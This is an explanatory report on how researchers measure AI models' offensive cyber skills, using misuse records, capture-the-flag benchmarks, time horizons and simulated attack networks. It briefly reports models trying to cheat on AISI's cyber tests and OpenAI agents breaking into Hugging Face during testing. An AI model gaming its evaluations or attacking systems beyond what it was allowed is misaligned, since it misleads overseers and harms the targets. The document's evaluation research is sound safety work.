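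Investigators can already use another format, Attack Flow, maintained by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, to record the evidence from an incident as a connected sequence of steps. If investigators also noted whether a person or a model chose each step, other researchers could study many attacks the way Guru and colleagues could study only one.

### Google's earlier data

Before Anthropic's study, the largest public collection of attempts to use AI in cyberattacks came from Google. For their 2025 paper, Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 instances from over 20 countries, which Google's threat analysts had catalogued. The paper's sources include the activity of known state-linked hacking groups on Gemini, Google's own model.

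Rodriguez and colleagues used the collection to choose seven common types of attack for testing AI models, so they published examples of AI use at each stage rather than each stage's share. Guru and colleagues later published shares for tactics. In the examples, attackers used AI to look up known software flaws and the staff of target organisations, add encryption to malware, and make fraudulent business emails more persuasive. After breaking in, they asked it for commands to manage Windows networks and tried to automate the theft of email from hacked accounts.

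The examples cover every stage from reconnaissance to data theft, so even early attackers used AI for more than preparation. But in most of them, a model explains something or writes a short piece of code for a person to use. None involves an agent running an intrusion by itself, as GTG-1002's agent did later that year.

The two datasets cannot show how fast this change happened because they count different things. Google counted instances of attempted use, mainly by state-linked groups, while Anthropic counted accounts belonging to anyone it had caught. The summary of Google's paper refers to "AI involvement in cyber incidents", but some of the attempts Google counted may not have been part of an incident, since a spy who asks a model about a software flaw may never attack anyone.

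Google's more recent findings suggest that attackers are using AI in later stages of an attack. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* that Chinese and North Korean hackers are using AI to analyse stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks. Spreading through networks was the rarest step in Anthropic's table.

### How the selection of accounts affects the results

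Each company saw mainly what attackers did with its own model. In Anthropic's study, 80 percent of the accounts had used Claude Code, a tool for writing and running software. An attacker who wants malware has good reason to choose it, but almost any cheap model can write thousands of phishing emails. The large share for malware development may therefore partly reflect what Claude is good at. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), from the security firm Palo Alto Networks, also describes attackers who broke into organisations with an open-source agent framework called Cairn. Anthropic may have no record of such attacks.

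Anthropic also could only ban accounts it noticed, and a request for malware is usually easier to recognise than a request to list the users on a network, which system administrators make every day. This bias probably makes preparation look more dominant than it is, but it would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap. For AI-assisted malware development and lateral movement to be equally common among Claude's malicious users, Anthropic would have to be about ten times as likely to catch someone seeking malware as someone seeking help with lateral movement.

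The rise in risk is much less certain, because better detection alone could produce it. Suppose that 100 low-risk and 100 higher-risk attackers use the service in each half-year. In the first half, the company catches 60 of the low-risk attackers and 30 of the higher-risk ones, so 33 percent of the accounts it bans are higher-risk. In the second half, it still catches 60 low-risk attackers, but better detection lets it catch 77 higher-risk ones. The higher-risk share of bans rises to 56 percent, even though the attackers have not changed.

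Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They point to the growth in work inside networks as a sign of a real change, but a company that got better at catching skilled intruders would also find more of this work. Anthropic has since adjusted its classifiers to look for the behaviour that the study linked to high risk. Its next dataset will probably contain more accounts that show this behaviour even if attackers change nothing, so a simple comparison with the current dataset would exaggerate any further rise.

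Both datasets record what people tried to do with AI. Guru and colleagues did not publish how many of the 832 users broke into anything, or how often the model's work was usable. Anyone can ask AI to write or disguise malware without having a victim, whereas an attacker who wants help with lateral movement normally needs to be inside a network already. Ranking the steps by successful attacks could therefore produce a quite different order from the one in Anthropic's data.

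## How well does AI do single attack tasks, and how is that scored?

Records of misuse show what attackers asked AI to do, but seldom whether it succeeded. To measure this, researchers give models attack tasks with a checkable result and count how many they complete. Most tasks test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a weak cipher, and leave out the rest of the attack chain. Between 2024 and 2026, the best models went from failing most of these tasks to completing nearly all of them in several test sets, although they remain much better at some skills than at others.

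### How a capture-the-flag task is scored

The most common test is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a self-contained security puzzle that ends when the solver finds a hidden string of text, the flag. People solve these puzzles in competitions and training. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 of them from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. They cover cryptography, web security, forensics, exploitation, reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions) and a few mixed skills.

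In one Cybench task, the model receives the source code of a small website that requires a password and a one-time code to log in. The source code contains only a dummy flag, so the model must get past the login on the running website to find the real one. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. A program checks for the real flag, so nobody has to judge the quality of the attack. The model scores 1 if the flag appears in a command's output or in the model's answer, and 0 otherwise, however close it came.

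Zhang and colleagues measured a task's difficulty by its first solve time, the time the fastest team took in the original competition. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In August 2024 the best of eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7 of the 40 tasks, or 17.5 percent. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. The main Cybench runs allowed one attempt of 15 turns. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, says that OpenAI makes 16 attempts at each task in its own CTF set and reports how often at least one of 12 succeeds. A model that succeeds on 20 percent of its attempts will succeed at least once in 12 attempts about 93 percent of the time, if the attempts are independent. The 12-attempt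 rate is more relevant when an attacker can keep retrying, but the single-attempt rate is the better measure when the first mistake will set off an alarm.

The scaffold around the model also affects the score. When Zhang and colleagues allowed three attempts and gave the models a more capable terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 17.5 to 20 percent, while GPT-4o's fell from 17.5 to 10 percent. A CTF score therefore describes a model with a particular scaffold and budget.

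### What partial credit adds

A score of 0 can mean that the model made no progress or that it failed at the last step. To distinguish these cases, Zhang and colleagues split the tasks into subtasks, questions that the model answers in order. The website task has five subtasks. The first is to name the file that contains the login details, and the last is to give the flag. GPT-4o got the second question wrong and the other four right, so it scored 4/5 for the subtasks and 1 for the flag.

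The two methods can rank models differently. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest subtask score, 46.8 percent, but solved only 10 percent of the tasks without the subtask questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly lower on subtasks (43.9 percent) but solved more whole tasks (17.5 percent). With 40 tasks, the difference between 10 and 17.5 percent is three tasks, so the ranking of the models is less informative than the gap between subtask and whole-task scores.

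Partial credit is the more useful measure when a person can do the steps the model misses. But the questions also give the model hints about what to look for next, so the 46.8 percent score probably overstates how many of the steps o1-preview would have managed without them.

ExploitBench, a newer test that Epoch AI describes, gives partial credit in steps. It contains 41 real flaws in V8, a program that runs JavaScript in web browsers. A model earns credit for each of 16 capabilities it gains over the program, and the full 16 if it can make the program run any code the model supplies.

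### BountyBench and real flaws

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws that outside researchers found in 25 real open-source systems, whereas the designers of a CTF plant its flaw themselves. Companies had paid the finders between $10 and $30,485 for each flaw. Each flaw is used for three tasks, making 120 in all.

| Task | What the agent has to do | What counts as success | Best score, 2025 |
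|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Find a flaw without being told where or what it is, and write an attack that uses it | The attack works on the current version but fails on a repaired one, or it disrupts the system | 12.5% |
| Exploit | Write an attack for a flaw described in the task | The attack works on the current version but fails on the repaired one | 67.5% |
| Patch | Repair a flaw described in the task | The system still works and the known attack fails | 90% |

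The check for Detect tasks can identify which flaw an attack used, whereas a flag shows only that the attack worked. In Lunary, a platform for AI developers, any user could delete another user's project because the code never checked who owned it. BountyBench runs the agent's attack on the original code and on a version with an ownership check added. If the deletion works only on the original, the agent must have found that flaw. But an agent that discovers a real flaw missing from the researchers' list scores nothing unless its attack also disrupts the system.

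Zhang, Ji and colleagues tested eight agents and gave each up to three attempts. OpenAI's Codex with o3 was the best at detecting flaws, but those it found were worth $3,720 in total, far less than the largest single award. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best at exploiting them. The agents did better when the researchers told them more about the flaw, which suggests that in 2025 finding flaws was the harder part of the work.

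The commercial programming agents were better at repair than at attack, scoring 87.5 to 90 percent on Patch and 32.5 to 57.5 percent on Exploit. The researchers' own agents were about equally good at both. The dollar values help show how much each flaw mattered to the company that paid for it, but not what a criminal would have earned from it, which might be far more or nothing.

### How unevenly skills have advanced

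In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private challenges. The challenges came from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, and covered skills the team considered costly for attackers. The model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11: both of the simplest, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones.

The model succeeded in 40 percent of challenges in operational security, which includes avoiding discovery and hiding who is responsible. Its success rate was 30 percent in malware development, 11.11 percent in gathering information and 6.25 percent in exploiting flaws. The team suggested that the operational security challenges depended less on long sequences of exactly correct commands. In the other categories, the model often got a command slightly wrong, fell back on generic strategies or kept trying small variations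 of something that had failed. Each category had few challenges, so the exact percentages carry little weight. If 6.25 percent means one success in 16 challenges, one more success would have doubled the rate.

In 2026 Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared two OpenAI models on 22 short tasks in three areas.

| Area | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
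| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once. It never failed in the first two areas, so the two tasks it never solved must both have been evasion tasks.

The DeepMind and Irregular results are not directly comparable, although they seem to show exploitation scores rising from 6.25 to 100 percent in under two years and scores for avoiding detection rising only from 40 to 52 percent. The two evaluations differ in their tasks, how they define each skill and probably their difficulty. DeepMind also set a tight limit of 30 commands and tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was one of Google's cheaper, faster models, not its strongest.

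The comparison between the two OpenAI models is sounder because both did the same tasks. Exploitation improved by 15 points and evasion by one. Evasion, the model's weakest area, is also where the users in Guru and colleagues' data most often wanted help. Many of them may have wanted only to disguise files, though, which is probably easier than working unnoticed on a computer that security software monitors.

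A perfect score on short tasks is weak evidence of how a model will do on harder ones. Irregular also ran FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Nobody planted a flaw in these systems or worked out an attack route in advance. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges (38 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 percent). GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Irregular grouped the challenges by how difficult it predicted they would be, and GPT-6 Astra's higher success rate on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that those predictions fit this model poorly.

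During these tests, GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system that let an attacker run commands on the server. Another was in a browser's JavaScript engine. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which keeps web content away from the rest of the computer. An attacker would therefore have needed a second flaw to take over an ordinary browser. Irregular concluded that the model could threaten real systems but had not succeeded against fully hardened ones. Irregular did the work with OpenAI, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

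### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Irregular's table puts vulnerability research and exploitation in one category, but they are different skills. Vulnerability research means finding a flaw, such as a program's failure to check the length of what a user types in, while exploitation means using that flaw to take control of the program. Epoch AI separated the two in June 2026, when it reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had described as a leap in both.

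To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and drew a trend line through the scores since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026 was about 7 months ahead of the line, meaning it scored what the trend predicted for a model released 7 months later. The 90 percent confidence interval is 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The two intervals overlap, but the models' scores differed widely on several of the hardest tests.

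This agrees with Anthropic's own account. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that the company worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into working exploits and combine them into complete attacks. This concern was one of its main reasons for restricting access.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear, partly because no benchmark of that skill still had room for higher scores. Epoch AI looked instead at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations. It was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May, after Anthropic had given companies access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. But the programme also included up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and companies that search much harder will find more flaws even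 with an older model.

Two other findings suggest that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This may overstate the small models' ability, because recognising a flaw is easier if somebody has already picked out the relevant code. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that several AI tools had reportedly already checked, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

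Epoch AI concluded that the model did better in this area mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. That could help attackers a good deal. For example, a model that can prove a flaw is real by exploiting it would have saved GTG-1002's operators some checking.

### Scores by level of human experience

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its short cyber tasks by how much experience a person would need to solve them. Of the 70 tasks in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), 18 are for technical people with little security knowledge, 25 for apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten.

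Models have progressed through these levels quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that they completed apprentice tasks just over 10 percent of the time in early 2024 and 50 percent of the time by late 2025. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed expert tasks 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

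These results are for the strongest models, which attackers may not be able to use freely. In its July tests, AISI also measured two models that anyone can download. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best restricted models released 4 months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one released 5 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The downloadable models also cost less per task on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time: $6.12 for GLM-5.2 against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who can wait half a year gets similar skill for less money, without a provider monitoring them. AISI warned that this pattern might not hold for the larger jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

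### How a time horizon is calculated

A four-level scale is coarse, so several groups also convert test results into a length of time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The calculation has four steps.

1. Researchers give each task a human time. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.
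2. They run the model on every task and record how often it succeeds.
3. They fit a curve to the results that shows how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.
4. They choose a reliability, usually 50 or 80 percent, and read from the curve the task length at which the model reaches it.

Suppose the fitted curve for a hypothetical model is p = 1 / (1 + t/60), where p is the chance of success and t is the time a human needs for the task, in minutes. At 60 minutes p is 0.5, so the model's 50 percent horizon is one hour. At 15 minutes p is 0.8, so its 80 percent horizon is 15 minutes. Quoting either horizon without its success rate can make the same model look four times better or worse.

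AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per task (the units of text that a model reads and writes), would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The model itself may need more or less time. The estimate applies only to tasks like those in AISI's set. Models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and easily finish others that people find hard, so a time horizon is not a firm limit on what a model can do.

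### How fast the horizon is growing

Researchers plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and calculate how long the horizon takes to double. In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time at 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold a year under the first estimate and about 5.9-fold under the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

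It could not tell partly because the test was nearly too easy for the models. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. When a model passes every task, there is no drop in its success rate to fit the curve to, so the upper end of the estimate is close to a guess. AISI also has only a few human timings for those six tasks, and another expert might have been much faster or slower.

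AISI set a low token limit so that old and new models would face the same conditions, and because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. But it allows up to 100 million tokens in its cyber ranges, where models attempt a whole simulated attack. The low limit understates what a well-funded attacker could get from any of the models. It may also understate how fast the horizon is growing, since AISI found that newer models benefit more from extra tokens.

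The pre-Mythos trend does not depend on any single model. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software engineering, a broader but related skill.

### Other estimates of the cyber horizon

Two further estimates give similar doubling times but very different horizons. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (June 2025), Sean Peters, an independent researcher, applied METR's method to five sets of security tasks. Peters reported a doubling time of about 5 months and a 50 percent horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of the time.

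Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used the same approach with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the firm's estimated doubling time as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The firm's 50 percent horizon for the best models was 3.2 hours, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*.

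| Estimate | Reliability | Horizon | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | 6 minutes | about 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, early 2026 | 50% | 3.2 hours | 5.7 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5 only) | 4.7 months |

The horizon in the second row is 32 times that in the first, which is five doublings in less than a year. At the growth rates the two studies found, there should have been about two. Most of the gap must therefore come from how the researchers measured the horizons. In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) gave each model a single attempt. Many of the human times also came from first solve times in competitions. The fastest team is much quicker than an ordinary expert, so these times make tasks look shorter than they are. Peters accepted that this could be a significant reason the horizons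 came out so low.

The Lyptus figure depends heavily on the token budget. The main tests allowed 2 million tokens. When the firm gave GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to a summary titled *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. Some of that rise may come from the second attempt rather than the larger budget, because rerunning only the failed tasks could raise the score but not lower it.

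The doubling time is safer for planning than the horizon, because a researcher who underestimates the length of every task by half will get a horizon half as long but the same doubling time. But the three studies share a method and tested some of the same models, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent measurements.

### What can make a score misleading

A test can become too easy to be useful. *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (Rathod, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic used, on each of ten trials, and that Anthropic no longer considers the test informative enough. Less than two years earlier, the best score had been 17.5 percent. When two models both score near the top, the test can't show which is better. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason some people saw little difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos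 Preview.

The highest possible score can also be well below 100 percent. ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face, contains 898 real flaws, and the model must use each one to run code of its choice. Its makers told Epoch AI that only about 60 to 70 percent of the flaws allow this. A model that scored 60 percent might therefore have succeeded on nearly all the flaws where success was possible.

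Contamination, the presence of test answers in a model's training data, instead makes models look better than they are. Competitors often publish their solutions online, where they can end up in training data. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Claude 3 beat the median human score on one university competition's 2022 finals but scored zero on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. The 2023 puzzles may have been harder, but that alone would not easily explain a fall to zero.

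To limit memorised answers, test makers can use recent tasks or secret ones. Nearly half of Cybench's tasks were newer than the training data of almost every model in the original study, but current models could have learned from years of published solutions. Irregular keeps its short tasks private, as it explains in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. GPT-6 Astra's perfect scores in two areas of that private set suggest that memory accounts for only part of the progress on public tests. However, outsiders cannot check whether the private tasks are sound.

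Models can also get answers in ways the test makers did not intend. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) found that every model it examined tried to break the rules of AISI's cyber tests at least sometimes. AISI therefore reviews the records by hand to keep such attempts from inflating its published scores.

Even an accurate score on a well-made CTF leaves out much of what makes an intrusion difficult. A real intruder can't be sure that a way in exists, while a CTF solver knows the test makers have checked that the puzzle can be solved. AISI notes that even its expert tasks test skills in isolation, but a real attack may require dozens of steps across many computers.

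## What happens when AI has to carry out many steps in a row?

A model that solves every puzzle in a set may still fail at an attack made up of similar puzzles, because each step of an attack depends on what the earlier steps produced. Researchers test for this with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model can safely attempt a whole attack. In April 2026, the best model finished one attack in 3 of 10 attempts. By November, two newer models were finishing a harder attack in every attempt.

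### What a range adds to single tasks

AISI built a range called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over entirely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", has seven steps and focuses on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment.

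In a puzzle, the test maker has already picked out the machine that matters, but in a range the model has to decide which of 20 machines to examine, remember a password until it becomes useful elsewhere, and notice when an approach isn't working. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a test built around realistic attack scenarios, describes models that do well at single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but often fail when they have to put such tasks in order, follow a plan that branches, or repair their own errors.

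Researchers score a model's performance on a cyber range by the average number of steps it completes over several runs and by the number of runs in which it reaches the final goal. An operator who wants to leave the model alone needs to know how often it reaches the goal. The average number of steps is more useful if the operator is ready to help, although it can be misleading.

### The arithmetic of a chain

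Suppose that a model has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each step, however the earlier steps went, and that a single failure ends the attack. The chance of completing two steps is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. The chance of completing all 32 steps is 0.9³², or about 3 percent. If the chance of success at each step is 99 percent, the chance of completing all 32 is about 72 percent.

| Success rate at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps | Average steps done before a failure ends the run | Average steps that need a person, if someone rescues every failure |
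|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 | 0.6 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 | 0.3 |

A model in the top row would look weak on a range, since it completes about 9 of the 32 steps before failing one. But if a person completed each step the model failed, the person would do only about three steps and the model would do the other 29. A model that almost always fails alone can therefore do about 90 percent of the steps in a successful attack. Whether this saves the person much time depends on which three steps are left, because the steps the model fails may also be the ones that take people longest.

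Small differences in success rate compound over many steps, so models that look alike on single tasks can differ widely on long ones. A model that succeeds at 98 percent of steps finishes 52 in 100 runs of a 32-step task, while one that succeeds at 99 percent finishes 72. Reliably telling those two models apart on single tasks would take hundreds of attempts. Irregular found smaller differences between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on single tasks than on multi-step scenarios, and GPT-6 Astra solved one scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before.

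### Why the steps are not independent

Real agents can retry a failed step. If a model succeeds at a step 90 percent of the time and its second try is independent of the first, both tries fail only 1 percent of the time. Allowing one retry at each step therefore moves the model from the top row of the table to the bottom row, raising its chance of finishing from 3 to 72 percent. Agents can also try a different route, since most networks offer more than one way from one computer to another, so a failed step need not end the attack.

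Retries help much less when a model keeps failing for the same reason. For example, a model that always succeeds at 31 of 32 steps but can't do the remaining one, because it doesn't understand the software involved, would never finish a run, however often it tried. Its average success rate would be 97 percent per step, and multiplying that rate across all 32 steps would wrongly predict that it finishes 36 percent of its runs. Help from one person who knows that software could raise its completion rate from zero to 100 percent.

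A mistake can also make later steps more likely to fail. An agent that wrongly records a password as valid, as Claude did in the GTG-1002 campaign, may base several later steps on it. As a result, some runs go badly from early on while others go smoothly to the end.

Multiplying success rates can thus underestimate a model that recovers well and overestimate one with a single fixed weakness. Risk models that multiply the success rates of an attack's stages have the same problem.

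### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, in tests that AISI published in April 2026. It completed an average of 22 steps across the ten attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The three finished runs account for much of that lead, since the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps.

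In May, AISI reported on a later version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

| Model | The Last Ones: finished runs | The Last Ones: average steps | Cooling Tower: finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 | None |
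| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Not stated | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 percent, and 6 in 10 with one between about 26 and 88 percent. The newer checkpoint was probably better, since it also finished a range that the earlier one had failed to finish, but these results do not establish that its success rate doubled. AISI concluded from the change that a model's abilities can jump without the release of a new model.

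Models first completed Cooling Tower later than The Last Ones, even though it has fewer than a quarter as many steps. If the steps were independent and equally hard, finishing 3 runs in 10 would require a success rate of 84 percent at each step of Cooling Tower and 96 percent at each step of The Last Ones. The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty because a test maker can count a long piece of work as one step or as five. The earlier checkpoint got stuck in the part of Cooling Tower that involves ordinary office computing, so its failure doesn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

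The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that models tend to stop at particular obstacles. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that averages 16 steps would finish about 2 runs in 10. Opus 4.6 finished none, which would happen by chance about 9 percent of the time. That is weak evidence by itself, but the freely downloadable model GLM-5.2 showed a similar pattern. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether such stalls happen because the model lacks the skill for one step or because it cannot sustain a long operation. An attacker could supply one missing skill by stepping in once, but would have to keep supervising a model that cannot sustain a long operation.

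*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, concluded in June that the AI systems of that period could complete some realistic attack tasks but were "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". The systems overlooked less visible ways in, struggled with long sequences of steps after a break-in, and left warning signs when defences were active. Their results also varied greatly between runs. A chain of steps produces such variation even if the model's skill is constant. With a 95 percent chance of completing each step, a model would fail within the first five steps in 23 percent of its runs and finish all 32 in 19 percent.

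### What a larger token budget buys

A long attack uses far more tokens than a single puzzle, since the model has to read the result of every command. An evaluator who sets a low token limit may therefore record a failure when the model has only run out of tokens. To measure the limit's effect, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in the AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave five models up to 100 million tokens per run of The Last Ones and tracked the share of its 32 steps the models completed as they used more tokens.

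Three of the five models were still improving when they reached the limit. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, at a high score but short of all 32 steps.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as levelling off if its score was rising by less than 1 percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. They measured the rise from half the token limit to the full limit, or from 50 to 100 million tokens, so a model met this test if its score rose by less than 0.3 points over that range. With five runs of 32 steps, one extra step in one run adds 0.6 points. Mythos Preview met the test, so its unfinished runs gained no steps from their last 50 million tokens. Something was stopping the model that further attempts did not overcome, and a person's help would be most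 useful in that situation.

On The Last Ones, the newer checkpoint stopped gaining from extra tokens well before the limit. AISI had reported in April that the earlier checkpoint kept improving up to 100 million tokens, and in May it expected recent models to gain from still more. That expectation may still hold for other models and harder ranges.

Models also do better on single tasks when they have larger token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI found that about 8 percent of the tasks in its set of single tasks were solved only after a model had used at least 10 million tokens. Those successes would all have counted as failures under the 2.5-million-token limit that AISI uses for time horizons. AISI and Irregular concluded in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*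 that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do.

Newer models solved harder single tasks, succeeded more consistently from one attempt to the next, and used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. For long attacks, the gain in consistency matters most, because every unreliable step lowers the chance of finishing the attack.

These large token budgets do not cost much. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 in July 2026, according to AISI, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. With DeepSeek V4-Pro it cost $1.19, so an attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. But DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5, and the extra runs would help little if they all stopped at the same step.

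The scaffold, meaning the software built around a model, can matter as much as the budget. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm and defence contractor, ranked 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Adding a cheap piece of software then closed the gap, according to *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026). A low score on a range may therefore show only that nobody has yet built the right scaffold for the model.

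### Zero Energy

The Last Ones was an easy target in several respects. It had no active defenders and little defensive software. Its designers had also arranged weaknesses in a sequence that led to the goal, so a model that kept looking would find the next one. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, helped review the design.

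Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that watches each machine for attacks. The designers planted no route to the goal. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), they wanted to learn whether models could find and use a way through such a network by themselves.

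AISI tested three OpenAI models by telling them to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research section and giving them no further guidance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
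| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault in the test equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The times and costs come from AISI's technical report, as summarised by Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as its predecessor and cost about 60 percent less. Its best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Some press coverage compared those five hours with the five months spent building the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a test is a different task from passing it. None of the accounts gives a time for human attackers on the same network.

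The model's 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 percent. Even that is higher than the 6 in 10 that Mythos Preview managed on the much weaker network of The Last Ones. Without a planned route, there is no fixed list of steps to count, so the published result is only whether a run reached the goal. It does not show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came, or how many times a person would have had to intervene.

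AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The model was also among those OpenAI was testing when hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so its failure here doesn't prove it was harmless. GPT-6.2 Astra did succeed, but its median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have turned at least half of its successes into failures.

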